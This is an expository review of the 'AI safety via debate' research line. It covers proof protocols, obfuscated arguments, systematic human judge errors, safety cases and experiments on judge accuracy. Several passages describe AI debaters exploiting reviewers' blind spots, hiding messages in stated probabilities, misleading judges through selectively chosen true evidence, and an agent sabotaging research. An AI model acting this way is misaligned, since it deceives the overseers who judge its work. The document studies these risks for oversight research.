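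The proof uses the textbook result that any PSPACE problem can be written as such an alternating statement for some polynomial-time H. With that H as the judge, Alice has a winning strategy exactly when the answer is yes.

The theorem therefore assumes a judge chosen to fit the problem, whose final verdict is correct by construction. It also assumes that the players play optimally, which could take exponential computation. Irving and colleagues describe the result as an analogy. They infer that above some threshold of judging ability, debate is limited mainly by the players' abilities, and they ask whether people are above it. One of their concerns is belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion.

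### A debate that ends in one verdict

Irving and colleagues give the example of counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice says there are 19 primes below 64, when there are 18. She has to give a count for each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to 19. If they do, at least one of them must be wrong. Bob points to a wrong count, and Alice has to split that half in the same way.

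| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 0–63 | 19 | 18 |
| 32–63 | 8 | 7 |
| 48–63 | 4 | 3 |
| 48–55 | 2 | 1 |
| 48–51 | 1 | 0 |
| 48–49 | 1 | 0 |
| 49 | 1 | 0 |

After six splits, the judge only has to decide whether 49 is prime. It equals 7 × 7, so Alice loses. A debate over the number of primes up to a trillion would take about 40 splits and would also leave the judge a single number to check.

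The outcome depends entirely on that last verdict. If the judge believes that 49 is prime, Alice wins and her count of 19 stands. If she had given the correct count of 18, the same belief would have made her lose, because Bob could have disputed the same ranges until she had to say that 49 is not prime.

### Obfuscated arguments

Bob found the wrong half each time because he could count the primes himself. If he can't count them, debate can fail even with a perfect judge.

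Suppose x is the product of two very large primes. Fast tests can show that x is not prime, but they don't reveal its factors, and no efficient method of finding them is publicly known. Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the possible factors up to the square root of x into ten ranges and says of each that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these ten statements is false. Bob knows that one is false, but neither he nor Alice can tell which.

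If Bob picks a range at random each round and Alice divides it into ten again, his chance of following the false statement through six rounds is one in a million. Otherwise, the debate ends with a true statement by Alice, and the judge correctly rules in her favor.

This is the obfuscated arguments problem, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues attribute to Barnes and Christiano (2020). The judge can't solve it by rejecting an argument whenever Bob says it has a flaw he can't find, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a long, sound argument.

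### Doubly-efficient debate

In a 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed protocols in which the honest player needs little more computation than the task itself requires, while the judge does far less work. They call this doubly-efficient debate.

One example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions are to find the relevant studies, leave out any with clear flaws, and combine the results statistically. Most of these steps are mechanical, but deciding whether a study has a clear flaw takes human judgment. In the theory, the instructions are a machine M that can send yes-or-no queries to an oracle O, which represents human judgment. The correct answer is defined as M's output.

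Alice argues for yes and Bob for no. A protocol has to meet two conditions:

- **Completeness.** If the correct answer is yes, an honest Alice can make the judge output yes with probability at least c, whatever Bob does.
- **Soundness.** If the correct answer is no, an honest Bob can keep that probability down to s or less, whatever Alice does.

Here c is above one half and s is below it. The dishonest player may use unlimited computation.

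If O always gives the same answer to the same query, a simple protocol achieves c = 1 and s = 0:

1. Alice writes out every step of M's work, including the answers that O would give.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, using at most one human judgment.

If Alice's final answer is wrong, at least one step doesn't follow from the steps it relies on. An honest Bob can find that step by running M himself. If all her steps are right, the judge will approve whichever one Bob chooses. One human judgment is therefore enough, even if M makes a million queries.

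In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) later calculated how much the judge has to read. For a computation by a circuit of simple logic gates, Alice writes down the output of every gate and Bob names one that is wrong. If the circuit has s gates, the judge reads at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, most of which give the location of Bob's gate. For a million gates, that is about 23 bits. The paper also proves that a number of bits proportional to log n is enough for any PSPACE problem with an input of n bits. These results assume that the players have unlimited computing power and that the judge makes no mistakes.

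The 2023 protocol avoids obfuscation because Alice has to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a companion post to the 2023 paper, points out that a model may have learned shortcuts that people can't check directly. If a solution takes 1,000 such shortcuts, and each takes 1,000 simple steps to justify, the full argument has a million steps. Alice could write far less by justifying only the shortcut that Bob disputes, but then Bob has to know which shortcut is wrong, and the obfuscation problem returns.

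The proofs also give both players access to O. In practice, the models would have to predict how people would answer, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that assuming very accurate predictions may overestimate the models' ability. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) raises a different concern, that debate assumes two equally able models, one of which is truthful, and develops proofs with a single model instead. The best-known theorems about single-prover proofs fail when the computation can consult an oracle, so the paper's proofs needed new methods.

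### When human answers vary

People may disagree about whether a study is flawed, so in the main theorem of the 2023 paper, each answer from the oracle O is an independent random draw, even when a query is repeated. The output of the machine M is therefore random too. The correct answer is yes if M outputs yes more than two-thirds of the time, and no if it outputs yes less than one-third of the time. The theorem covers only machines that meet one of these two conditions on every question.

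Alice goes through M's steps in order. When M needs a human judgment, she states the probability of a yes, say 0.75. To decide which answer goes into the transcript, each player picks a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and drop the whole-number part, so 0.6 and 0.9 give 0.5. If the result is at most 0.75, Alice records a yes. The result is uniformly random if either player picks uniformly at random, so a dishonest player can't control it.

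Bob can object to any probability Alice states. The judge then collects new human answers to that one query and rules for Alice if the share of yes answers is close enough to her probability. If Bob never objects, the judge accepts the last line of Alice's transcript without using any human judgments.

Small errors in Alice's probabilities could add up over a long transcript. The theorem therefore requires M to be K-Lipschitz, which means that if no oracle probability changes by more than δ, the probability that M outputs yes changes by less than K × δ. K measures how fragile the procedure is:

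- Suppose M outputs yes only if 1,000 judgments are all yes, and each is certain to be. If each probability falls to 99.99%, M outputs yes only 90.5% of the time. K is about 1,000.
- Suppose M follows the majority of 1,001 judgments, and each has an 80% chance of being yes. Even a drop to 60% would hardly ever change the majority. K is about 3.

The theorem gives c = 3/5 and s = 2/5 and requires a number of human judgments proportional to K². For a fixed K, this number doesn't grow with task length. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the savings are significant only if K grows more slowly than the square root of the number of steps. The procedure that needs 1,000 yes answers in a row doesn't meet this condition.

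The random oracle O allows for disagreement among people but not for a mistake that most of them make. Suppose 80% of reviewers would overlook a serious flaw in a study. The correct probability that O answers yes to "this study is sound" is then 0.8, because O defines what is correct. If Alice notices the flaw and states 0.1, and Bob objects, she will almost certainly lose.

### Twenty million judgments

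Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, restate the protocol with its constants. They set d = 150K, rounded up to a whole number. If Bob objects to a human judgment, the judge collects 192 · d² · log 100 answers. For K = 1, this gives

192 × 150² × ln 100 = 4,320,000 × 4.605 ≈ 19.9 million

The 19.9 million answers are independent answers to the same query. The calculation uses natural logarithms because the original proof cancels the logarithm against a power of e. With base-2 logarithms, which Holland and colleagues use to measure information, the figure would be 28.7 million.

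The number is so large because the judge rejects Alice's probability if it differs from the observed share by 1/(4d) or more, which is a sixth of a percentage point when K = 1. The honest players also have to estimate each probability precisely, which, by the formula, takes about 50 million simulated answers per query for a task with 1,000 steps. Even so, the protocol guarantees only a 60% chance of the right verdict. Taking the majority verdict of 101 independent debates would raise that to about 98%, but could require 101 times as many human judgments.

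Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose these constants to make the proof work, not to estimate how many answers a real debate would need. The proof caps the judge's chance of a sampling error at 2%. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound that the proof doesn't use, gives the same cap with 3.3 million answers. The growth with K² is harder to avoid, since halving the error of an estimate takes four times as many samples. At K = 10, the original formula gives about 2 billion answers.

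Holland and colleagues also show that Alice keeps some freedom even when the verdict is correct. At K = 1, she can shift each stated probability by almost 1/2,400 with very little effect on her chance of winning. She can use the direction of each shift to encode a hidden message for anyone who reads the transcript, and more steps allow a longer message. In their illustration, a debater proves that a bridge is unsafe while choosing evidence that also hints at neglected maintenance, which the question did not cover. They propose letting Bob object to a consistent lean across many steps, which reduces this freedom but gives the judge more work.

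### What the computer-checked proof covers

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a version of the main theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The Lean version differs slightly from the published protocol. For example, it uses an outside source of randomness instead of the players' own numbers, and different constants. Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise trusting the Lean version's constants when in doubt. Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, called the result "a fairly simple theorem" and the paper "just a baby step".

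The Lean proof shows that the conclusion follows from the definitions, but a proof checker can't test whether those definitions describe human judges. In the theorem, the oracle O can be any assignment of probabilities to queries, and "correct" means correct according to O. The theorem therefore holds even for an oracle that usually gives the opposite of the truth.

### Prover-estimator debate

Checking the deduction is still worthwhile, because published proofs contain errors. One example is the main theorem for prover-estimator debate, a 2025 protocol that returns to recursion and tries to deal with obfuscation directly. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026, revised version) corrects a mistake in the theorem that came from the original definition of stability.

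In this protocol Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The protocol works out what these imply for the original claim. If they differ from Bob's earlier figure in the direction that Alice predicted, she gains points in proportion to the difference. If they differ in the other direction, she loses points.
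5. Alice picks a subclaim, and the players repeat steps 2 to 4 for it.
6. In the last round, a human judgment takes the place of Bob's subclaim estimates.

One of the ten ranges contains a factor of x. For each range, Bob assigns a probability of 0.9 to the statement that it contains no factor. Suppose Alice picks one of these statements at random and says that 0.9 is too low, and a human immediately decides whether the statement is true. She gains 0.1 the nine times out of ten that it is true and loses 0.9 the one time it is false. Her average gain is zero, so obfuscation no longer gives her an advantage.

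**Soundness.** For any strategy that Alice uses, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that some Bob can hold her average score to

(probability that her answer is correct) / ρ^(d+1) + η

where d is the depth of the recursion, η is a small error and ρ is the stability parameter explained below. This Bob makes estimates that Alice can't tell from the truth on average. His size is proportional to 2^(3q)/η², among other factors. With three subclaims, 2^(3q) is 512, but with ten it is about a billion, so q has to stay small. The proof constructs Bob's strategy using the true answers, which nobody could afford to compute. It therefore shows that a suitable Bob exists but doesn't provide a practical way to find him.

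**Completeness.** An honest Alice can guarantee herself an average score of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) if she can answer every subclaim correctly and her way of splitting the question is ρ-stable. A split is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε, however the errors are correlated.

Suppose a conclusion depends on what the majority of a set of studies find, and two-thirds of them support it. Overturning it would take errors in a quarter of the supporting studies, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that ρ is 4. A proof with q essential steps is more fragile. If exactly one step is wrong, and every step is equally likely to be the wrong one, then each has only a 1/q chance of being wrong, but the conclusion always fails. So ρ equals q, and the protocol loses its advantage over checking the whole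 argument.

With ρ = 4 and d = 3, an honest Alice scores at least 1/256 on average. An Alice who is right half the time scores at most 1/512 plus η. Telling the two apart requires η to be below 1/512, which multiplies the size of Bob's strategy by more than 260,000.

Only completeness requires stability. If a true argument is unstable, an honest Alice may fail to win with it, but instability does not help a false argument win. The protocol therefore errs on the side of rejecting good arguments.

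The assumption about human answers is stricter here than in the 2023 theorem with random answers. The oracle is again a fixed function whose answers define the truth, and the scoring gives its verdict the most weight. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, Alice can gain or lose at most 1 point in the last round, while everything before it is worth at most a third of a point in total. A wrong human answer can therefore make a truthful Alice lose more points than she could have earned in the rest of the debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues name systematic errors in human input as a problem for future protocols.

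### Does debate need an unbiased judge?

Aran Nayebi, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, considers debate's reliance on an accurate human judge a basic limitation. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), Nayebi writes that debate "relies critically on exact verification by a correct and unbiased human judge". An earlier version, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), makes the same point about the human oracle and adds that the 2023 protocol excludes problems whose solutions have no reasonably short argument that a person could check.

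The 2023 theorem allows human answers to vary at random, so the word "exact" is too strong for it. Nayebi's own table of alignment frameworks lists debate as robust to noise. The rest of the objection is correct if the goal is a true answer, because with a biased oracle the theorems guarantee only the answer that oracle implies.

The theorems have a limited aim, which *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes as giving models the same incentives in training as they would have if human judgment were unlimited. Debate reduces a judgment too large for anyone to make, such as whether a whole research review is sound, to a small one, such as whether a particular study has a clear flaw. It doesn't correct errors in the small judgment. This still helps if people judge small questions more accurately than large ones, as they probably do in many cases.

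This reply is weaker when Alice also proposes the solution. In one version of the 2023 protocol, she writes a plan and argues that it would pass an extensive human review. The correct answer is yes if any such plan exists. Suppose only one in a billion possible plans would pass, and all of those are harmful plans whose flaws people consistently miss. By the theorem's definition, the answer is still yes, and Alice wins the debate honestly if she finds one of them.

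## Debate when human judges share a mistake

The debate theorems define the correct answer by what people would say, so a mistake that most people make becomes part of the definition. Irving splits the safety of debate into two questions: whether the full procedure that debate shortens would give safe results, and whether training produces debaters who match it. Shared human bias can make the full procedure's results unsafe, even if training produces debaters who match it.

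Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* describes the hardest case as one where the oversight signal has systematic errors and the model is smart enough to exploit them. It compares the model to a student who is smarter than the teacher and may learn to write answers that earn high grades even when the student knows they are flawed.

In a 2025 post, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) looked for a debate protocol that tolerates some systematic human errors.

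### An allowance for wrong answers

The post assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions from a distribution μ:

Pr_{x∼μ}( people answer x wrongly ) ≤ ε

The protocol deals with these errors by letting Bob, who argues that Alice's statement is false, replace some of the human answers. He picks a rule R that marks questions making up at most a fraction ε of μ. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, he can replace the human answer with any answer he likes.

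An honest Bob can mark exactly the questions that people get wrong and supply the right answers, so Alice can't win by relying on a human mistake. But a dishonest Bob can use the same allowance to replace correct answers with wrong ones. If both players have unlimited computing power, at equilibrium Alice can win only if she has an argument that survives errors on any ε-fraction of questions.

For example, suppose there are 10,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can overwrite 100 answers. He can defeat an argument that depends on a single human answer, but not an argument that 260 of 301 studies support a conclusion, because 100 changes would still leave a majority of 160 to 141.

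Limited computing power makes the equilibrium harder to interpret. A table of R would need an entry for every possible question, or more than 10^30 entries if questions are 100 bits long. A realistic Bob needs a short program instead, which can mark errors that follow a pattern but not ones scattered irregularly. The post leaves open what the equilibrium would then show.

As a partial solution, the protocol could save a copy of Bob, called Cliff, after Bob has seen the question under debate. To find out whether R marks a question, the protocol asks Cliff and then resets him. It checks that Cliff stays within the allowance by asking him about a sample of questions from μ, which requires no human answers. In a sample of 10,000, Cliff would mark about 100 questions if his overall rate were 1%, and about 200 if it were 2%.

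However, Cliff has to work out a great deal in advance. Building him up gradually during the debate might help, but different branches of an argument can involve overlapping questions, so the protocol can't simply divide the allowance among the branches.

### Which questions count

The post explicitly leaves μ unspecified. It could be the distribution of questions that people normally receive or the distribution that trained debaters steer toward.

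Suppose human reviewers judge debates about AI research between Alice and an honest opponent, Bob, who disputes every false claim she makes. Before training, Alice's false claims are spread evenly over 100 kinds. The reviewers catch 99 kinds but always miss one, the claim that a model's training data contained no test questions when it contained reworded copies. They therefore wrongly side with Alice 1% of the time. Training rewards Alice for winning, so she learns to make only the kind of false claim that the reviewers miss. The reviewers are now wrong about every claim they judge, although they would still catch 99% of her original false claims.

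Bob can exploit errors too, because he only has to find one correct step that people would wrongly reject. If people reject a random 1% of correct steps, 99.3% of correct 500-step arguments contain at least one such step.

A low error rate on natural questions is therefore not enough to make ordinary debate safe. The overwriting rule helps, but it creates a dilemma in choosing μ.

If μ is the natural distribution, an honest Bob can mark every claim about reworded test questions, and Alice's false claims fail. But a dishonest Bob can also defeat most true claims. With ten million equally likely natural questions, 1% is 100,000, probably more than any debate would ask. One commenter made a similar point by replacing people with an oracle that knows which computer programs eventually stop. Only a tiny fraction of the oracle's answers bear on any one program, so Bob could overwrite all of those.

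The commenter assumed that Bob picks R after seeing the debate question, as he does in the version with Cliff. Making him choose earlier would limit a dishonest Bob. An honest Bob could still use one rule for every debate, since the questions people get wrong stay the same, but he would have to know all those questions in advance.

If μ is the induced distribution, a dishonest Bob can interfere much less, but the assumption about human accuracy fails because the reviewers are wrong about every claim Alice now makes. An honest Bob can correct only 1% of these errors.

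Developers can at least observe the induced distribution by collecting the questions that trained debaters ask. They would have to test people on new questions as training continues. Tests based on mistakes in human research may not be a good substitute, since *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* predicts that AI agents will make errors unlike human ones.

### Estimating the error rate without true answers

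A commenter also asked how anyone could verify ε by experiment, given that many of the questions have no known true answer. The reply contained two suggestions.

One way to estimate the error rate of quick answers is to spend more effort on a sample of the questions, for example by giving them to teams with more expertise and time. If the teams correctly overturn 15 of 500 quick answers, the error rate is at least about 3%. If they overturn none of 300, we can be 95% confident that the rate of errors they can detect is below 1%. Neither figure includes mistakes that the teams share with everyone else. The sample also has to come from the right μ, which is hard to know, as acknowledged in the reply.

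The other suggestion is for developers to raise ε until the protocol stops making progress on the task, then lower it a little. The reply concedes that this "isn't amazing". The method measures how many errors the arguments can tolerate, which may have little to do with how many errors people make. If progress stops at an ε of 2% and people are wrong 5% of the time, developers would set ε just under 2% and get no warning that it was too low.

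Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) face the same problem in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use, and theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. They expect random errors to average out during training, so they focus on systematic ones. Training uses a model that simulates human judges, so systematic errors can come from the humans' own mistakes or from the model simulating their judgments incorrectly. If each error rate is at most 1% on the same questions, the combined rate is at most 2%.

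For evidence that human input is good, Buhl and colleagues suggest testing people in fields such as mathematics, where the answers are known, though accuracy there may not carry over to other fields. In those fields, researchers could look for known biases, such as the confirmation bias that Recchia, Mangat and colleagues study in *Confirmation Bias*, but could miss unknown ones. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be among the hardest parts of the safety case.

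Their sketch also suggests that what counts as a "low enough" level of systematic error depends partly on how the system is used. They assume each of the agent's errors is as harmful as possible, then ask how many bad actions sabotage would take. An agent that takes 10,000 actions with an error rate of 0.1% makes about 10 errors. That is probably acceptable if sabotage takes 50 bad actions, but not if it takes 5.

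Their sketch also requires the agent's final paper to pass several separate debates. Like any repeated check, this doesn't help if the judges are all prone to miss the same flaw.

UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a list of open research problems, asks whether human judgments would improve if researchers pooled them, gave more weight to confident ones, or let people discuss them first. Confidence weighting should help if people are less sure when they are wrong, but it would make a shared mistake worse if people held it confidently. *Can we trust the judge?* proposes modeling debate judges with signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell true claims from false ones from a tendency to say yes. To estimate the two separately, researchers normally need some claims whose truth is known.

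### Robust computations and a single prover

If a conclusion would stay the same despite some wrong answers, one debater may be enough to verify it. *How to Avoid Debate* calls a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. The fraction is of the answers in a single computation, so there is no μ to choose. A 1%-robust computation with 10,000 human answers gives the same output after any 100 of them change. If a changed answer leads to different questions later, the computation continues with people's answers to those questions.

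The condition must hold for every input, so a procedure that follows the majority of 1,001 judgments is not robust if any input could produce a very narrow majority. If the split is 801 to 200, changing 300 judgments cannot reverse the result, but if it is 501 to 500, changing a single judgment can.

For robust computations, the simplest of the paper's protocols works as follows:

1. The prover runs the whole computation and lists every question with its human answer.
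2. It sends the verifier a cryptographic hash, a short code that commits it to the list.
3. It proves, using a standard cryptographic method, that the computation outputs yes with the listed answers.
4. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random and checks them by asking people.

If more than a fraction ε of the listed answers are wrong, the chance that the sample misses all of them is at most

(1 − ε)^(2/ε) ≤ e^(−2) ≈ 13.5%

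If less than a fraction ε of the answers used in the computation are wrong, robustness ensures that the output matches what people's real answers would give. For ε = 1%, the verifier needs 200 human answers, whether the computation uses ten thousand or ten million. Checking 459 would reduce the chance of missing the wrong answers to 1%.

This protocol assumes that the prover can't break the cryptography. Two other protocols in the paper work even against a prover with unlimited computing power. The number of human answers they need also grows roughly like 1/ε, and it grows further when questions depend on earlier answers. A single query is enough if the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, but such an oracle is a more natural model of an encoded database than of human judgment.

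Some condition like robustness is unavoidable. The paper cites a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no efficient single-prover method works for every computation with an oracle. For example, if a conclusion needs 1,000 yes answers and the prover falsifies one of them, checking 200 at random will miss the false answer 80% of the time.

Like the debate theorems, this one guarantees only the output that human answers imply, but robustness also protects against some human error. If people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions in the computation, correct answers would lead to the same output. A shared mistake can easily exceed that limit. For example, 1%-robustness doesn't help if people overlook the same flaw in 300 of 1,000 studies.

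Nobody knows how many real tasks are robust. The paper describes the robustness assumption as natural, because an output that changes with a few error-prone answers wouldn't mean much. It suggests adding redundancy by rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority.

Asking several people each question and taking the majority answer reduces random error, but it doesn't necessarily make a computation robust. A procedure that needs 1,000 yes answers fails if just 0.1% of them change, which is one answer. If five people answer each question, changing three answers to the same question is enough, which is only 0.06% of the 5,000 answers. Independent lines of evidence for the conclusion would help more, because no single judgment would then be essential.

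The paper leaves the formal treatment of redundancy and tests on realistic tasks to future work. It also assumes that the verifier has a description of the computation, which excludes tasks that nobody knows how to break into steps. UK AISI calls for experiments with people on a closely related question, how much small changes affect the outcome of oversight protocols, and says it knows of no earlier work on this.

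### True statements that mislead

The assumption about ε covers only wrong answers, but a debate can mislead people even if every answer is right. Holland and colleagues point out that a debater can often choose which true claims to present, how to frame them and what order to put them in.

In their bridge example, suppose inspectors have found 20 defects, 10 typical of poor maintenance and 10 typical of poor design. Six are enough to prove that the bridge is unsafe, and Alice cites six maintenance defects. A reader starts out thinking that the two causes are equally likely, and expects 70% of the defects to be maintenance defects if poor maintenance is the cause and 30% if poor design is. If the reader treats Alice's six as a random sample, they become 99.4% sure that poor maintenance is the cause, whereas the full list would have left them at 50%.

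In this example, Alice's claims are all true and the verdict is correct, so ε could be zero. Bob has no wrong answer to overwrite, and asking more people about each defect wouldn't help, because the missing information is how Alice chose the six.

Holland and colleagues' theorems about hidden messages measure how much a transcript reveals, but not whether it misleads the reader. Holland and colleagues cite Hu and colleagues' work on how language models can manipulate beliefs without directly false claims as evidence that true statements can mislead.

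Their proposed check for a consistent lean in Alice's stated probabilities becomes more sensitive as it covers more steps. At K = 1, a window of 256 steps can catch shifts of 1/2,400, roughly the size discussed earlier. An honest Alice still wins at least 60% of the time when she is right, while an Alice who keeps shifting her probabilities by that much wins less than 1% of the time. But the check compares Alice's numbers with human judgments, so it wouldn't catch an Alice who states every probability accurately but selects her evidence.

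A debater can also use a word in two senses. Alice might argue that a model is reliable, meaning that its answers are consistent, and that reliable models, meaning those whose answers are correct, are safe to use. A judge who sees only one of these claims could reasonably accept it, but together they don't show that the model is safe. Buhl and colleagues note that cross-examination can prevent this by penalizing inconsistency between claims, but prover-estimator debate lacks this protection.

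They also warn that a debate about whether a paper contains untrue claims might miss claims that are true but subtly misleading. Debating each action the agent takes while preparing the paper would reduce this risk somewhat. Developers could also have the models debate whether the paper selects its evidence fairly, but this again relies on human judges, who may share mistakes about what counts as fair.

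## How accurate debate judges have been in experiments

The debate theorems assume that people can correctly answer the small question left at the end of a debate in which both debaters have made their best moves. Most experiments instead measure how often a judge picks the right answer after seeing a whole debate. The judge may pick the wrong answer through their own error or because the honest debater missed the best argument, and may pick the right one because of what they already knew.

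Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears from a single adviser. In the standard version, the adviser has to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees with it is right 50% of the time. In open consultancy, the adviser argues for whichever answer it thinks is right. This version is harder for debate to beat, because if the adviser is right 75% of the time, a judge who always agrees with it is too.

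### Debates about a story the judge can't read

For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues recruited 19 people, most of them university debaters, to argue and judge. The debaters could read a science-fiction story. The judge, who couldn't, had to choose between two answers to a hard question about it. In each turn a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation that the judge knew to be genuine. On average, a round could reveal at most 1.8% of the story.

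Judges decided when to stop. Their score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. If a judge already gave the correct answer a probability of 80%, another round improved the score only if it raised that probability to about 83%.

In an experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. In 46% of the wrongly judged debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. If those debates had been judged correctly, accuracy would have been about 91%. In consultancy, 52% of errors happened because the adviser obscured the evidence, and a more skilled adviser would obscure it better. Greater skill should therefore make judges more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. However, when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate did no better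 than consultancy. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 was not yet good enough at arguing and deceiving for a difference to appear.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as debaters in a similar hidden-story test. Debate helped both human judges and weaker AI judges, and more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate. In consultancy, stronger advisers made the judges less accurate because the judges agreed with them more often.

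In both experiments, debate gave the judge quotations from a text that the judge couldn't otherwise see. That advantage is smaller when nothing is hidden from the judge. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested AI judges on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and coding. Debate beat standard consultancy, but they point out that consultancy is probably a weak baseline. They didn't find a significant advantage over judges who answered without help, which would have been stronger evidence for debate.

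### When people know the adviser is usually right

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who talked with a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. But when Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the transcripts, they found that on MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, people who answered correctly had taken fewer turns with the model (4.5 on average, against 5.6), and people were most accurate when they hadn't consulted it at all.

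Much of the benefit could come from people answering when they know the answer and otherwise accepting the model's. If a person knows 30% of the answers and the model is right 70% of the time on the rest, this strategy gives 79% accuracy without the person evaluating any arguments. Its advantage over the model alone disappears once the model knows everything the person knows. The evidence for this explanation is only a correlation between long conversations and mistakes, and hard questions could cause both.

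Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments. In the first, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They could talk with GPT-3.5, which answered three of the four correctly. Half the participants first read arguments the model had written for both answers, a minimal form of debate.

Accuracy was 55% before the conversations. Afterwards it was 69% for people who hadn't read the two arguments and 73% for people who had. Copying the model's answers would have given 75%.

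The published counts allow a rough estimate of J, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. Participants reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model was wrong, so they failed to reject about 63% of its wrong answers. Their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they accepted about 82% of its correct answers, which makes J about 0.2. This estimate overstates J, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model supported the correct answer during the conversation. In an exploratory analysis, Recchia and colleagues found that reading both arguments made people more accurate when the model was wrong.

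The second experiment gave people more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions, spending about 20 minutes researching each one online. They saw GPT-4's answer first and knew it was usually right (its actual accuracy was 75%). Half also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Accuracy was 73% with the research questions and 74% without them, so neither group did better than it would have by copying GPT-4's answers, despite about 16 hours of research per person.

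Participants were more confident in the model's answer after doing their research, even when it was wrong. Their comments suggest that this was because they took finding nothing that contradicted the model as support for its answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. The error is systematic, since it moved people on average toward the same wrong answers. Experts also thought that, when GPT-4's answer was wrong, only 39% of the research questions were likely to lead a non-expert toward the truth.

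Neither experiment tested a multi-turn debate, and both used only two-choice questions. Still, Recchia and colleagues know of no published test in which an oversight method beat open consultancy when the judges were human and the adviser was a frontier model.

### Debates that contradict what the judge believes

Two other studies measured beliefs before and after a debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used less familiar topics, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The study had 507 participants across five conditions, and about half of the participants began with a false belief about the general topic.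 Claude Opus 4.5 argued for both a true and a false statement, with three turns of up to 100 words per side.

| Study | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | about 50% | 84% | about 50% | 74% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The rise in the last row is statistically significant, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The percentages match 38 and then 53 correct answers among 92 people. With so few people, the 95% interval for the final accuracy runs from about 47% to 68%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. The group also started below 50%, so new random guesses would have raised its score too. The 9-point difference in final accuracy between debate and consultancy could well be luck.

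More encouragingly, 74% of people who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right, compared with 61% of everyone. Debate also raised the accuracy of group votes from 43.1% to 62.5%. Weighting the votes by confidence raised it only slightly more, to 65.3%.

AI judges did less well. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When Claude Sonnet 4 was instructed to hold a false belief about the topic, debate lowered its accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1%. Carro and colleagues caution that such a judge may partly be following its instructions to play a role. They wrote the true and false statements themselves and did not have experts check them.

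### Debate as a source of reward labels

In training, the judge has to decide whether a model's answer deserves a reward. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested AI judges on this decision. One copy of a strong model proposed an answer, and another copy, the critic, agreed or disagreed with it and explained why. A weaker model then decided whether the answer was correct. The baseline was open consultancy, which had no critic.

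The judge was scored by macro-F1, which averages its performance on correct and incorrect answers. If 70% of answers are correct, a judge that accepts every answer is 70% accurate but has a macro-F1 of 41%. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
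| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 |
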